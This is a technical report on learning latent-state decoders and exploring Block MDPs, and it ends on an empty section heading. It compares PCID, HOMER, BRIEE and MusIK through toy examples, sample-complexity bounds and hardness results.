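Two observations are forward inseparable if every action gives them the same distribution over next observations. For backward inseparability, suppose the preceding observation-action pair is drawn from a distribution u that gives every pair positive probability. Two observations are backward inseparable if, for every such u and every pair (x, a), the probability that (x, a) came before is the same given either observation. They are kinematically inseparable if they are both forward and backward inseparable.

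For the machine with the worn "flip" button, which works nine times in ten, let u be uniform over all displays and both buttons. If the current display is lit, the probability is 0.45 that the previous display was dark and the button was "flip", 0.5 that it was lit and the button was "stay", and 0.05 that it was lit and the button was "flip" (a failed flip). These probabilities are the same for every lit display because the chance of its particular noise pattern, 1/2²⁰, cancels from the numerator and denominator. For a dark display, they are 0.45 for lit with "flip", 0.5 for dark with "stay" and 0.05 for dark with "flip". The two distributions differ, so lit and dark displays are separable.

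The definition requires agreement under every u, but checking one u that covers all pairs is enough. If the probabilities agree for that u, then P(x₁ | x, a) = k·P(x₂ | x, a) for some constant k that is the same for every x and a, so the probabilities also agree under every other u.

The backward half also suits exploration because of the constant k. The chance that a policy reaches x₁ is the sum, over all pairs (x, a), of the chance that the policy is at x and takes a, multiplied by P(x₁ | x, a). Since P(x₁ | x, a) = k·P(x₂ | x, a) for every pair, every policy reaches x₁ exactly k times as often as it reaches x₂. Since k does not depend on the policy, the policy that is best at reaching x₂ is also best at reaching x₁.

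Suppose a state produces one set of observations 80% of the time and another set 20% of the time. A policy that reaches the state in 90% of episodes gives the two sets probabilities of 0.72 and 0.18, while a policy that reaches it in 50% gives them probabilities of 0.40 and 0.10. The first policy makes each set 1.8 times as likely as the second does, and no policy can make one set more likely while making the other less likely.

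An agent can therefore give itself a reward of 1 for landing anywhere in a backward-inseparable group. The policy that maximizes this reward reaches every observation in the group as often as any policy can, even if the group contains infinitely many. One such policy per group gives a policy cover. In the environment with the random start, s7 and s8 are not backward inseparable, because the agent reaches one through s3 and s6 and the other through s4 and s5, so it learns a separate policy for each.

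The backward half alone can merge different latent states without harming exploration. Suppose a door leads to room A or room B with equal probability, and the exit is on the left in A and on the right in B. No policy can reach one room more often than the other, so a single policy covers both. The forward half separates the rooms, since going left reaches the exit only in A. An agent that explores with backward groups must therefore use them only as targets and choose its actions from the observation itself, as the policies of Misra and colleagues do.

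The approach relies on a limited number of groups. *Learning Markov State Abstractions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) argues that learning a separate policy for each group is impossible when states vary continuously, and proposes slightly weaker conditions that do not need discrete groups. Its training objective also enforces a version of kinematic inseparability, which helps prevent representation collapse.

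### Four rules on one machine

Suppose the machine gets an extra pixel that acts as a lamp, and a third button that switches the lamp on or off. One of the 20 noise pixels also becomes slow, changing by itself only once in ten presses. The other 19 are still random at every step, and only state R gives a reward. The rules then give different groupings.

| Rule | Keeps | Discards | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|
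| Reconstruction with a one-bit code | One bit about the pixels that vary most | Nearly everything else, usually including the state | 2 |
| Predicting the last action | State and lamp | Slow pixel and random pixels | 4 |
| Bisimulation, once rewards are known | State | Lamp, slow pixel and random pixels | 2 |
| Kinematic inseparability | State, lamp and slow pixel | Random pixels | 8 |

If the reward later moved from the state to the lamp, the two bisimulation groups would be useless, while the eight kinematic groups would still hold all the information the agent needs. But each additional slow pixel would double the number of kinematic groups, even though the agent could still influence only which of the four combinations of state and lamp it was in.

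## How can an agent learn the hidden states and explore at the same time?

An agent has to collect its own data to learn a decoder, the rule that groups observations. Misra and colleagues point out that the agent needs data from the whole environment to learn a good decoder, but cannot reach the whole environment in a reasonable time without one.

The two-state machine shows why exploration needs a decoder. Suppose both buttons have worn, so that each has its own effect with probability 0.9 and the other button's effect with probability 0.1. An agent that can read the state can be in R at step 10 with probability 0.9, because only its last press has to work. An agent that cannot read the state has to fix its nine presses in advance. A sequence meant to end in R then does so only if an even number of presses misfire, which has probability 0.57, close to chance.

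A decoder needs exploration because random actions may rarely reach the states it must learn to recognize. Suppose an environment has two buttons, and one wrong press at any step leads to a bad state for the rest of the episode. An agent that presses at random is still in a good state after 20 presses about once in a million episodes, so it would need about ten million episodes to collect ten observations from that state.

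Now suppose the agent already knows how to reach the good state after 19 presses. It goes there every time, presses a random button and lands in the next good state half the time, so it needs about 20 episodes to collect ten examples of that state. The algorithms PCID, HOMER and MusIK do this at every step. They learn to recognise the states at step 2 and find policies that reach them, use those policies to collect data for step 3, and continue to the end of the episode. BRIEE instead learns about all steps at once.

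### Policy covers and reachability

The step-by-step algorithms pass a policy cover from each step to the next. A policy cover is a small set of policies that together reach every latent state about as often as possible. For a latent state s, let μ(s) be the highest probability with which any policy reaches it. Du and colleagues define an ε-policy cover as a set that contains, for every s, a policy that reaches s with probability at least μ(s) − ε. Misra and colleagues instead require a fraction of μ(s), and their algorithm finds policies that reach each state with probability at least μ(s)/2.

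On the worn machine, two policies cover each step after the start. One aims for L at that step and the other for R, and each succeeds with probability 0.9. If the agent runs each policy in the cover and then takes a random action, it collects data on every pair of latent state and action. From that data it can work out a good policy for any reward, even one chosen only after exploration.

Reachability is the assumption that every latent state has a policy that reaches it with probability at least η_min, for some fixed η_min greater than zero. On the worn machine η_min is 0.9. A state that hardly matters can make η_min tiny. Suppose that once in a million presses the machine also jams for the rest of the episode and shows a special display. No policy finds it jammed at step 2 in more than one episode in a million, so η_min falls to 0.000001. Yet ignoring the jammed state would lower the reward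 by at most 0.0001 over an episode of ten presses. An algorithm that must cover every state needs far more data on this machine, for almost no benefit.

### PCID: guessing what came before

Du and colleagues' algorithm, PCID (Policy Cover via Inductive Decoding), uses the agent's recent past in place of the missing labels. When it reaches step h, it already has a decoder and a policy cover for step h − 1.

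The agent picks a policy from that cover at random, follows it to step h − 1 and takes a random action. It records the decoded state, the action and the next observation x′. It then uses regression to fit a function that takes x′ and returns one number for every pair of previous state and action. The target is 1 for the pair that occurred and 0 for all others. Squared error is smallest when the function returns the average target for each pair given x′, which is the probability that the pair came before x′.

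Du and colleagues call this list of probabilities the backward probability vector, and they prove that every optimal solution of the regression returns it exactly if the class of candidate functions can represent it. The vector is the same for all observations from one latent state because these observations are kinematically inseparable.

On the worn machine, the agent starts in L and presses a random button. In 1,000 episodes, about 500 end with a lit state pixel, and the agent pressed "flip" in about 450 of those. The regression therefore returns about 0.9 for "flip" and 0.1 for "stay" on every lit display, and the reverse on every dark one.

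At step 3, the cover sends the agent to L and R equally often, and the vectors have four entries:

| Current state | L, stay | L, flip | R, stay | R, flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| R | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.05 |

The absolute differences between the rows add up to 1.6, out of a possible 2. That gap lets PCID sort the displays by clustering. It picks any output of the regression as a centre, groups it with all outputs within a threshold distance, and repeats with the rest until none are left. Each cluster becomes a latent state, and the decoder assigns a new observation to the nearest centre. The clusters' names don't matter, because the agent only needs to tell them apart.

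PCID then estimates a small table of transition probabilities by counting how often each decoded state and action led to each new decoded state. To find a policy that reaches R at step 3, it gives R the value 1 and L the value 0 and works backwards. At step 2, "flip" in L and "stay" in R both have the value 0.9. At step 1, both buttons have the value 0.9, so the first press does not matter. PCID repeats this for every cluster to get the cover for step 3, then moves on.

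A simpler version is enough when transitions are deterministic. Every policy in the cover is a fixed sequence of actions, and at each step the agent only has to try each known sequence followed by each action. On the unworn machine, that means trying four candidates at step 10 out of 512 possible sequences. The displays that follow one sequence all come from the same latent state, so PCID can average the regression's outputs over many of them before clustering. It also doesn't need a decoder for the previous step.

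For PCID, Du and colleagues assume a separation margin γ > 0, meaning that the backward vectors of any two latent states at the same step differ by at least γ when all state-action pairs from the previous step are equally likely. Deterministic environments always have γ = 2, because each state-action pair leads to only one state. The worn machine has γ = 1.6.

The environment with two rooms behind one door, where the exit is on the left in A and on the right in B, violates the assumption. Both rooms have the same backward vector, because the agent can only reach them by opening the door. The distance between the vectors is therefore 0, and PCID puts the rooms in one cluster. Its policies choose actions by cluster, so they go the same way in both rooms and find the exit half the time, while a policy that chooses actions from the observation can always find it. Changing how often the data contains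 each previous state-action pair would not help, because if two backward vectors are equal when all previous pairs are equally likely, they are equal under every other distribution.

Reachability matters because the margin in the agent's data can shrink when a state is hard to reach. Du and colleagues give an example with a single action. One state leads to E or F with equal probability, and another leads to E with probability 0.1 and to F with probability 0.9. If the agent visits both states equally often, the vectors of E and F differ by 0.95. If no policy reaches the second state in more than one episode in a thousand, the difference in the agent's data shrinks to about 0.003. The agent then needs a very accurate regression to tell E and F apart.

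### HOMER: telling real transitions from mixed-up ones

HOMER, the algorithm of Misra and colleagues, removes the separation assumption and allows a random starting state. At step h, the agent again runs a random policy from the previous cover and then takes a random action, but it does this twice to get two independent transitions. It then flips a coin to decide what to add to the training set. On heads, it stores the first transition (x, a, x′) unchanged. On tails, it first replaces x′ with the next observation from the second transition. A classifier then learns to tell the real triples from the mixed ones.

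A bottleneck turns each of the two observations into one of N symbols, and the classifier receives only those symbols. The classifier can do well only if the symbols keep the information that distinguishes real transitions.

The best possible classifier follows from Bayes' rule. After x and a, a real triple contains x′ with probability P(x′ | x, a). A mixed-up one contains it with probability ρ(x′), the overall frequency of x′ in the data. Because the coin is fair, the probability that a triple is real is

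f(x, a, x′) = P(x′ | x, a) / (P(x′ | x, a) + ρ(x′)).

In a Block MDP, the chance that the new state produces this particular x′ appears in every term and cancels, so the observations matter only through their latent states. If the agent has visited L and R equally often on the worn machine, a transition from a dark display to a lit one after "flip" is real with probability 0.9/(0.9 + 0.5) = 0.64. After "stay", the probability is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5) = 0.17. The noise pixels don't affect these probabilities, and two symbols are enough to reproduce all of them.

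Now suppose the best classifier gives two next observations, x₁ and x₂, the same symbol. Its answers for x₁ and x₂ then agree for every x and a. Since f/(1 − f) equals P(x′ | x, a)/ρ(x′), it follows that

P(x₁ | x, a)/ρ(x₁) = P(x₂ | x, a)/ρ(x₂) for every x and a.

The ratio between the two probabilities is therefore the same for every x and a, so x₁ and x₂ are backward inseparable, and the same policy is best at reaching each of them. Similarly, if two current observations share a symbol, the factor ρ(x′) is the same in both answers, so the two observations have the same distribution over next observations and are forward inseparable.

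The argument needs a class of classifiers that contains f, and data on every earlier observation and action, which the previous cover is meant to supply. N must also be at least the number of kinematically inseparable groups. If N is too large, the classifier may split lit displays by some noise pixel without predicting any worse. HOMER then learns two policies for reaching R, which takes extra episodes but is otherwise harmless.

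For each symbol, HOMER gives the agent a reward of 1 for reaching an observation with that symbol at step h, and searches for the policy that maximizes this reward. It uses Policy Search by Dynamic Programming (PSDP), which starts at the last action and works backward. At each earlier step, the agent follows a policy picked at random from that step's cover, takes a random action, and then follows the policies it has already found for the later steps. A learning routine uses the results to choose the best action for each observation.

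When the target is the exit, PSDP first finds that going left works in room A and going right works in room B. It then moves back a step and finds that opening the door always leads to the exit. The policies take the observation as input, so they work even if A and B share a symbol. Misra and colleagues built their test environment, a combination lock, around pairs of states like these rooms.

PSDP optimizes the whole policy again for every target because the best policy for reaching a state at one step may not be part of the best policy for reaching a state at the next. Suppose button 1 leads to room A or room B with equal probability. Button 2 leads to A with probability 0.8, button 3 leads to B with probability 0.8, and both otherwise lead to a dead end. Either room always leads to the garden. The best policy for reaching A uses button 2, and the best policy for reaching B uses button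 3. Extending either policy reaches the garden in 80% of episodes, while button 1 reaches it every time. Misra and colleagues use a similar example to prove that extending old policies is not enough.

PCID uses decoded states as regression targets and as inputs to policies, so a mistake at one step causes errors at the next. HOMER also avoids this problem, because it uses its symbols only as targets for exploration, but the assumption that the policy class always contains a policy that picks the best current action must then hold for each of HOMER's own rewards too. HOMER also still needs reachability. If the cover misses a state at step h − 1, the classifier gets no data on what follows that state and may merge states that only that data could separate.

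### BRIEE: test functions and a bonus

Zhang and colleagues object that reachability is a strong assumption that nobody can verify in advance. Their algorithm, BRIEE (Block-structured Representation learning with Interleaved Explore Exploit), avoids this assumption by using optimism, as tabular methods do. In each round, the agent runs its current policy up to each step, takes random actions from there, and stores the transitions. It then learns a new decoder for each step from all the data so far, computes exploration bonuses from the decoded states, and plans a new policy for the reward plus the bonus.

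The decoder comes from two competing searches. A test function is any function that assigns a number to the next observation, such as "1 if pixel 1 is lit, otherwise 0". In a Block MDP, the average of a test function after taking action a at observation x depends only on a and the latent state behind x. So if a decoder is right, then for every test function, a table with one entry for each decoded state and action can predict the average as well as any other predictor.

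On the worn machine, suppose pixel 1 shows the state but the current candidate decoder reads pixel 5, which is noise. The agent has visited L and R equally often. One search looks for a test function that a rival decoder predicts much better than the candidate does, and finds "pixel 1 is lit". The candidate mixes L and R together, so it predicts 0.5 for every pair and has an average squared error of 0.25. The rival, which reads pixel 1, predicts 0.9 or 0.1 and has an error of 0.09. The other search then looks for a new decoder that predicts all the test functions found so far, and picks one that reads pixel 1. The two searches alternate until no test function shows a difference in error above a small threshold.

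The candidate must be compared with a rival because its error alone would be misleading. Even the true decoder has an error of 0.09 here, since nobody can predict when a worn button will misfire. Subtracting the rival's error from the candidate's leaves 0.16, the part that a better decoder would remove.

The bonus for a decoded state ŝ and an action a is

b(ŝ, a) = α/√(λ + N(ŝ, a)), capped at 2,

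where N(ŝ, a) is the number of times the agent has taken a in ŝ, and α and λ are constants that the algorithm sets. With α = λ = 1, the bonus falls from 1 for an untried pair to 0.1 after 99 visits. Unlike a count over displays, a count over decoded states rises quickly. The algorithm recomputes the counts in every round, because a new decoder can sort the old data differently.

Early decoders may be wrong about places the agent has hardly seen. Zhang and colleagues guarantee a good decoder only on the data collected so far, and only better coverage in later rounds can correct its errors elsewhere. They prove that the planned policy's value, including the bonus, is almost never below the true best value. If the policy does much worse than planned, it must have spent time on state-action pairs the agent knows little about. The new data reduces that ignorance, so this can't happen in many rounds.

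The jammed machine is no longer a problem, because a bonus of at most 2, collected once in a million presses, adds almost nothing to the value of any plan, so the agent doesn't pursue it. BRIEE also doesn't need PCID's separation assumption, PCID's fixed start, or HOMER's policy class.

PCID and HOMER finish exploring without rewards before they look for a good policy. BRIEE can use rewards from the beginning, although Zhang and colleagues assume that the agent knows the reward function. With the reward set to zero, BRIEE only explores. Because it learns all steps together, it should also extend to tasks without fixed episodes, where a policy has to work at every step. However, its two competing searches are harder to run than ordinary supervised learning and make the guarantee weaker when high accuracy is required.

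### MusIK: predicting an action from its distant result

MusIK (Multi-step Inverse Kinematics), which Mhammedi, Foster and Rakhlin (2023) present in *Representation Learning with Multi-Step Inverse Kinematics*, needs neither reachability nor a contest. It works forward one step at a time and uses no bonus. (Steier calls HOMER's exploration optimistic, but HOMER uses no bonus either, and Mhammedi and colleagues classify it as non-optimistic.)

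"Inverse kinematics" here means predicting an action from observations before and after it. Using consecutive observations fails in the eight-state environment because it merges s7 with s8. From s1, a1 leads to s7 and a2 leads to s8, while from s2 the destinations are swapped, so recovering the first action from the first and third observations requires telling s7 from s8. MusIK therefore predicts an action from the current observation and one that may be many steps later.

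The agent can also use this prediction to choose actions. Suppose it tries each of the three buttons in the garden example 100 times, and reaches the garden 100 times with button 1, 80 times with button 2 and 80 times with button 3. If an episode ended in the garden, the probability that the agent pressed button 1 is 100/260 = 38%, compared with 31% for each of the others. Because the agent chose its buttons with equal probability, the button it most likely pressed is also the one most likely to lead to the garden. A predictor of past actions can therefore serve as a policy for reaching any state it can recognise.

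MusIK builds a cover for step h by working backward from step h − 1 to step 1. When it reaches step t, it already has a set of partial policies that run from step t + 1 to step h. The agent follows a random policy from the cover for step t, takes a random action a and then follows a randomly chosen partial policy j. MusIK trains a predictor to estimate the probability of each pair (a, j) from the observations at steps t and h. The predictor depends on the observations only through a decoder from the decoder class, so training it also finds the decoder.

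For each decoded state i at step h, the agent now has a longer partial policy. To follow it, the agent decodes its observation at step t, picks the pair (a, j) that most often came before i, takes action a and then follows partial policy j.

Predicting j lets the agent work out which number goes with which state. The numbers given to decoded states are arbitrary, so the decoder trained for step t may give the number 1 to the state that an earlier decoder called 2. The agent therefore cannot assume that partial policy number 1 leads to the state it now calls 1.

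The resulting policies depend on more than the current observation, because the choice of j at one step affects all later actions. A general policy with memory could need a table that grows exponentially with the horizon, but these policies need only a decoder and a small table for each step, plus the number j, which is carried from step to step.

MusIK, by Mhammedi and colleagues, ignores any state that no policy reaches with probability at least ε, a small threshold. For every other state, the cover contains a policy that reaches it at least a quarter as often as the best policy does. With ε = 0.01, MusIK ignores the jammed state and reaches R on the worn machine with probability at least 0.225. This guarantee is much weaker than PCID's, but the agent can make up for it when collecting data by running about four times as many episodes. A version of PSDP then uses the cover to find a near-optimal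 policy for a reward that depends on the latent state and the action.

Mhammedi and colleagues explain that earlier step-by-step methods relied on reachability to keep errors from compounding across steps, and nobody knew whether such a method could work without it. Their proof for MusIK compares the real environment with an extended version and a restricted set of policies, for which some benefits of reachability hold automatically. Among computationally efficient methods that learn only a decoder, BRIEE was the only earlier one that did not need reachability. MusIK replaces BRIEE's contest with a standard prediction problem and drops HOMER's assumption about policies, but the decoder class must still contain the true decoder.

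### Later work

*The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) removes that last assumption. The learner has a set of policies but no class of emission maps and no class known to contain the true decoder. This setting is much harder because PCID, HOMER, BRIEE and MusIK rely on a decoder class to carry over what they learn from one observation to others in the same block.

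*Necessary and Sufficient Oracles* (2025) studies which supervised-learning problems an agent must be able to solve to explore a Block MDP. It considers regression on single observations and on pairs of observations, and it covers both agents that can only play episodes from the start and agents that can also return to any observation they have already seen. HOMER's classifier and MusIK's predictor both work on pairs of observations collected in episodes played from the start.

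Such methods are needed only when the latent states stay hidden during training. A simulator can often reveal them, and learning a decoder is then ordinary supervised learning on labelled examples. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) discusses this advantage and cites proofs that learning in a Block MDP without latent-state information is strictly harder than regression on single observations.

*Asymptotically optimal reinforcement learning in Block Markov Decision Processes* (2025) studies regret, the total reward an agent loses while learning. Du and colleagues acknowledge that building a policy cover first suits this goal poorly, because the agent spends many episodes on places that turn out to be worthless. The 2025 method clusters observations into latent states and pools the data within each cluster, which makes exploration bonuses shrink faster. Wrongly clustered observations bias the estimates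 and complicate exploration. The method relies on structural assumptions under which random exploration provides enough data for the clustering. That is plausible on the worn machine, where random presses soon lead to both states, but not in an environment where one wrong press ends all progress.

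## How much data and computation does the problem require?

HOMER, BRIEE and MusIK each have a proven upper bound on the number of episodes they need to find a policy within ε of the best. All three bounds grow polynomially with the number of latent states S, the number of actions A, the horizon H and 1/ε, but with very different exponents. They grow only logarithmically with the number N of candidate decoders and do not depend on the number of possible observations.

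The table gives bounds for six algorithms, as restated by Zhang and colleagues and by Mhammedi and colleagues, without constants and most logarithms. Three of the algorithms have not appeared earlier in this report. OLIVE searches a set of candidate value functions. REP-UCB learns a model of the whole environment, including the emission map, and explores with bonuses. MOFFLE, a method for low-rank MDPs, learns only the features φ. In the table, η is the reachability constant η_min and G is the number of candidate emission models. The last column gives each bound's value for 3 latent states per step, 10 actions, H = 100, ε = 0.1, η = 0.5 and log N = log G = 1, with rewards that total at most 1 per episode.

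| Algorithm | Episodes | Main requirements besides a class with the true decoder | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLIVE | A²H³S³ · log N / ε² | Unlimited computing time | 2.7 × 10¹¹ |
| HOMER | AHS⁶(S²A³ + log N) / min(ε², η³) | Reachability and a suitable policy class | 6.6 × 10¹¹ |
| REP-UCB | A²H⁵S⁴ · log(NG) / ε² | A class with the true emission map | 1.6 × 10¹⁶ |
| MusIK | A²H⁴S¹⁰(AS³ + log N) / ε² | None | 1.6 × 10¹⁹ or 1.6 × 10⁴⁵ |
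| MOFFLE | A¹³H⁸S⁷ · log N / min(ε²η, η⁵) | Reachability | 4.4 × 10³⁴ |
| BRIEE | A¹⁴H⁹S⁸ · log N / ε⁴ | Known rewards | 6.6 × 10³⁹ |

MusIK has two entries because its S means something different. Mhammedi and colleagues assign every latent state to a single step and let S count the states of all steps together, so three states per step over 100 steps make S = 300. They note that this convention loses no generality "up to dependence on H". The formula contains S¹³, so that dependence is a factor of 100¹³, or 10²⁶, and putting S = 3 into the formula gives a number smaller than the theorem supports by that factor.

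HOMER's figure holds only if η³ is at least ε², which here means that for each latent state, some policy reaches it in at least 22% of episodes. With η = 0.01 the bound rises to 6.6 × 10¹⁵, and with η = 0 there is no guarantee. MusIK was the first computationally efficient method that needs only a decoder class, makes no reachability assumption, and has a bound that grows only as 1/ε². No algorithm can improve on 1/ε², because Block MDPs include ordinary tabular MDPs as a special case. BRIEE's bound grows as 1/ε⁴ because it trains decoders against test functions, so halving the tolerance ε multiplies its bound by 16 and MusIK's by 4. PCID is not in the table. Zhang and colleagues object that its bound grows polynomially, instead of logarithmically, as the permitted probability of failure shrinks.

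An agent that could see the latent states would need far fewer episodes. The tabular rate S·A·H³/ε² allows a reward of up to 1 per step. If the reward is at most 1/H per step, the rate becomes S·A·H/ε², which is 300,000 episodes in the example.

### Bellman rank, and an algorithm nobody can run

Steier traces the idea behind OLIVE to 2017 work by Jiang and colleagues that introduced the Bellman rank. This rank measures how many essentially different mistakes a candidate value function can make.

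A candidate f predicts the total future reward of taking action a at observation x. Its Bellman error at one step is the gap between f(x, a) and the reward received plus the best value that f predicts at the next observation. The correct value function has an average error of zero everywhere. For any other f, the average depends on how the agent reached the step. Suppose a policy π chooses all the actions before step h, and at step h the agent takes the action that f rates highest. In a Block MDP, once the agent is in latent state s, the observation comes from q(x | s) regardless of what happened before. So the average error is

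E(π, f) is the sum, over the latent states s, of the probability that π reaches s at step h times the average error of f in s.

These averages form a table with a row for every policy and a column for every candidate. Each entry is an inner product of two vectors of length S, so the table has rank at most S, however many policies, candidates and observations there are. The Bellman rank is the largest rank of such a table over all steps, so it is at most 3 in the example.

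OLIVE starts with all the candidate value functions. In each round, it picks the remaining candidate that predicts the highest total reward and runs the policy that takes the actions this candidate rates highest. OLIVE stops if the policy earns the predicted reward. That policy is optimal, because the correct value function is still among the remaining candidates and none of them predicts more. If the policy earns a different amount, the candidate must have a non-zero average error at some time step. OLIVE then collects data at that step with the same policy and discards every candidate whose average error on this data is not zero.

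The rank limits how often this can fail. Each policy has a vector of three probabilities, one for each latent state at step h. A surviving candidate has zero average error under all the vectors tested so far, and therefore under every linear combination of them. If it fails under its own policy, that policy's vector must be linearly independent of the earlier ones. This can happen at most three times per step, so 100 steps allow at most 300 failures. Sampling error complicates the argument and adds a logarithmic factor. One batch of data can test all the candidates, because the agent acts at random at step h and each candidate uses the episodes in which the random action matches its own choice.

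The hard part is picking the candidate. A candidate consists of one function for each step, and the tests tie each step's function to the next. With a billion functions per step, 100 steps allow 10⁹⁰⁰ combinations. The data requirement stays modest because it depends on the logarithm of that number, which is only about 2,000, but the list is far too long to search. Mhammedi and colleagues describe the task as a search under non-convex constraints that must hold at all steps at once. Dann, Jiang and colleagues had already shown in 2018 that this search is intractable even for tabular MDPs. Tabular MDPs are easy to solve by other means, so the difficulty comes from OLIVE's method and not necessarily from the problem.

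### How to read a bound of 10³⁹ episodes

At a thousand episodes per second, running the number of episodes given by the bounds in the example would take 21 years for HOMER and about 2 × 10²⁹ years for BRIEE. Yet both algorithms solved a 100-step combination lock on ordinary research budgets, and BRIEE consistently needed fewer episodes than HOMER despite its much larger bound.

An upper bound gives a number of episodes that is enough in every environment that meets the assumptions. That number may be far larger than needed, either because the environment at hand is much easier than the worst one or because the proof's estimates are loose. A factor of A¹⁴ usually comes from multiplying several cautious estimates, and nobody has shown an environment in which the number of episodes BRIEE needs grows that fast. Comparing two upper bounds therefore doesn't predict which algorithm will be faster.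 Proving that one algorithm is faster would require showing that its upper bound is below a lower bound for the other.

The bounds do show how the requirements grow with the horizon H. A lock with ten actions has 10^H action sequences, or 10¹⁰⁰ at 100 steps, which is vastly more than BRIEE's bound. The bound falls below the number of sequences only at about 36 steps. For shorter horizons, it guarantees no improvement over trying every sequence, at least when transitions are deterministic.

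The formulas also help identify which assumption matters most. HOMER's bound grows without limit as η approaches zero, and every bound grows with log N. An agent may therefore need more data if it starts with less knowledge of what a decoder might look like, the extreme case being no knowledge at all.

### Learning without a decoder class

If any assignment of observations to latent states is possible, log N is roughly the number of observations n, and the bounds in the table are no better than those for tabular learning. *Nearly Optimal Latent State Decoding in Block MDPs* makes this point and studies how much the block structure helps by itself. The number of observations is finite, and the learner must assign each one to a latent state using a fixed data set of T episodes of H steps, collected by acting at random.

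No algorithm that behaves sensibly when the environment changes slightly can, on average, misclassify fewer than about

n · exp(−(TH/n) · I)

observations. Here TH/n is the average number of times that an observation occurs in the data. The quantity I depends on the environment and measures how much each occurrence reveals about the latent state, through what came before it and what followed. It is zero when two latent states have the same outgoing transition probabilities and proportional incoming ones, which is the condition for kinematic inseparability.

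The two-button machine has n = 2,097,152 displays. After n steps, about 37% of them have never appeared, and without a decoder class the data give no information about those. Classifying every display correctly takes more than n · log n / I steps, where n · log n is about 30 million. With the class of 21 single-pixel rules, ten labelled displays were usually enough.

The algorithm that nearly attains the bound works in two stages. The first counts how often each observation followed each other one. Apart from sampling noise, the resulting tables have low rank, because observations from the same latent state have proportional rows. A spectral method removes much of the noise by keeping only the few strongest patterns in each table, and clustering the cleaned rows gives a rough decoder. The second stage moves each observation in turn to the cluster that makes its recorded transitions most likely.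 It repeats this several times, because each correction improves the evidence about the other observations.

For an agent that must be ready for any reward, including rewards that depend on the observation itself, the required number of steps falls from the order of n²/ε² to n/ε², where ε is now the loss per step. On the machine with ε = 0.1, it falls from about 440 trillion to 210 million. For a single known reward, it falls from n/ε² to n · log(1/ε) + 1/ε², or from 210 million to about 5 million. The n · log(1/ε) steps are for learning the decoder, and the 1/ε² steps are for learning to act once the agent has it.

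These results assume that the probabilities of any two transitions out of the same state, or into the same state, differ by at most a constant factor, so random actions soon reach every state. A combination lock violates this assumption. The proofs also treat S and A as fixed while n grows.

*Asymptotically optimal reinforcement learning in Block Markov Decision Processes* starts with the same random play and clustering, then adds optimistic exploration over the recovered latent states. The agent's regret after T steps grows like √T + n, and a matching lower bound shows that no algorithm can improve this dependence on T and n across the whole class. The best earlier bound was √T + n². Without any structure, some environments force regret of order √(nT).

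On the machine, n² is about 4.4 × 10¹², so for the first four trillion steps the earlier bound is larger than anything the agent could have lost. The new bound is smaller, but it multiplies n by S³A + SH³, which is about 2,000 for ten presses per episode. With that factor included, it falls below √(nT) only after roughly 10¹³ steps, so the word "asymptotically" in the title is an important qualification.

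A learner can also be given a set of policies instead of a decoder class. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Li, 2025) studies how to find the best policy in such a set, which may not contain an optimal one. The spanning capacity of the set is roughly the largest number of state-action pairs that its policies can reach between them in any environment. Li proves that spanning capacity determines how much data is needed in the worst case when the learner can sample from any state, but that a small spanning capacity doesn't guarantee that a small amount of data is enough when the learner must start each episode from the beginning.

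Block MDPs have low coverability: a single distribution that visits each latent state equally often covers what any policy visits, to within a factor of S. Low coverability alone does not make policy search feasible when the set of policies is complicated. Li constructs a problem with constant coverability in which every learner needs an amount of data exponential in the horizon, even if it can return to states it has seen. For Block MDPs, *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* proves that policy search is feasible if the agent can both return to earlier observations and start from a distribution that covers the latent states.

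### Exploration is at least as hard as prediction

The efficient algorithms in the table are efficient in the sense that they run quickly if we don't count the time spent in an oracle, a supervised-learning routine that each one calls. Searching through all N decoders instead would take time proportional to N, which is infeasible for neural networks.

Some of that computation is unavoidable, because an algorithm that explores Block MDPs can also be used to solve regression problems. Suppose each display x has a label y, either 0 or 1, and the probability that y is 1 depends only on the latent state behind x. Finding that probability is a regression problem. We can turn it into a two-step environment in which the agent sees x and chooses a number a between 0 and 1. The agent then moves to a "win" state with probability 1 − (a − y)² and to a "lose" state otherwise. If the label is 1 nine times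 in ten, choosing 0.9 wins with probability 0.91, choosing 1 with probability 0.90, and choosing 0.5 with probability 0.75. The policy that wins most often therefore chooses the correct probability, so a fast exploration algorithm would give a fast regression algorithm.

Regression can require a lot of computation even when it needs little data. Suppose the machine's state is R exactly when an odd number of the pixels in some secret subset are lit. Twenty pixels allow about a million subsets, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 14, so a modest number of labelled displays identifies the right subset. But if the labels are noisy, nobody knows how to find the subset quickly when there are many pixels. This problem is called Learning Parities with Noise (LPN), and the best known algorithm for k pixels takes time on the order of 2^(k/log k) or more, depending on the noise.

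Golowich and colleagues consider this kind of hardness uninformative about reinforcement learning, because neural networks predict well in practice on problems that are intractable in theory. They instead ask whether exploration is computationally harder than prediction, and they construct environments where it is.

A simplified version uses the two-button machine, except that each episode starts in L or R at random. Each display consists of a random string of bits, one further bit, and an encrypted copy of the state. The further bit is the parity of a secret subset of the string's bits, flipped if the state is R and then flipped by noise with probability ½ − δ, where δ is small. The encrypted copy makes the environment a Block MDP, because a decoder with the secret key can read the state from it, but it doesn't help a learner without the key.

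A regression learner has labels that hint at the state. Adding the label to the parity bit modulo 2 removes the state and leaves an ordinary LPN problem with a little more noise. An exploring agent has no labels, so it can only compare the two displays of an episode, whose states are related through the button it pressed. Adding their parity bits also removes the state, but both bits are heavily noisy. If two noise sources flip a bit with probabilities ½ − δ₁ and ½ − δ₂, together they flip it with probability ½ − 2δ₁δ₂. With δ = 0.01 and labels that are right three times in four, the regression learner has an advantage over guessing of 2 · 0.01 · 0.25 = 0.005, and the exploring agent has 2 · 0.01² = 0.0002. The number of samples needed to detect an advantage is proportional to one over its square, so if the regression learner needs 40,000 samples, the exploring agent needs 25 million.

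That gap is only polynomial. To prove a gap larger than any fixed polynomial, Golowich and colleagues assume that the running time of LPN algorithms grows faster than any polynomial in 1/δ when the noise is extreme. They prove that for every constant C there is a family of Block MDPs in which exploration takes at least (H·A·S·log N)^C times as long as regression. The full proof needs long horizons, because random actions already explore well when there are only two steps. It also restricts the regression problem to data that some policy in the family could produce, so it does not show that exploration is harder than regression on arbitrary data distributions.

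### Which oracle is enough?

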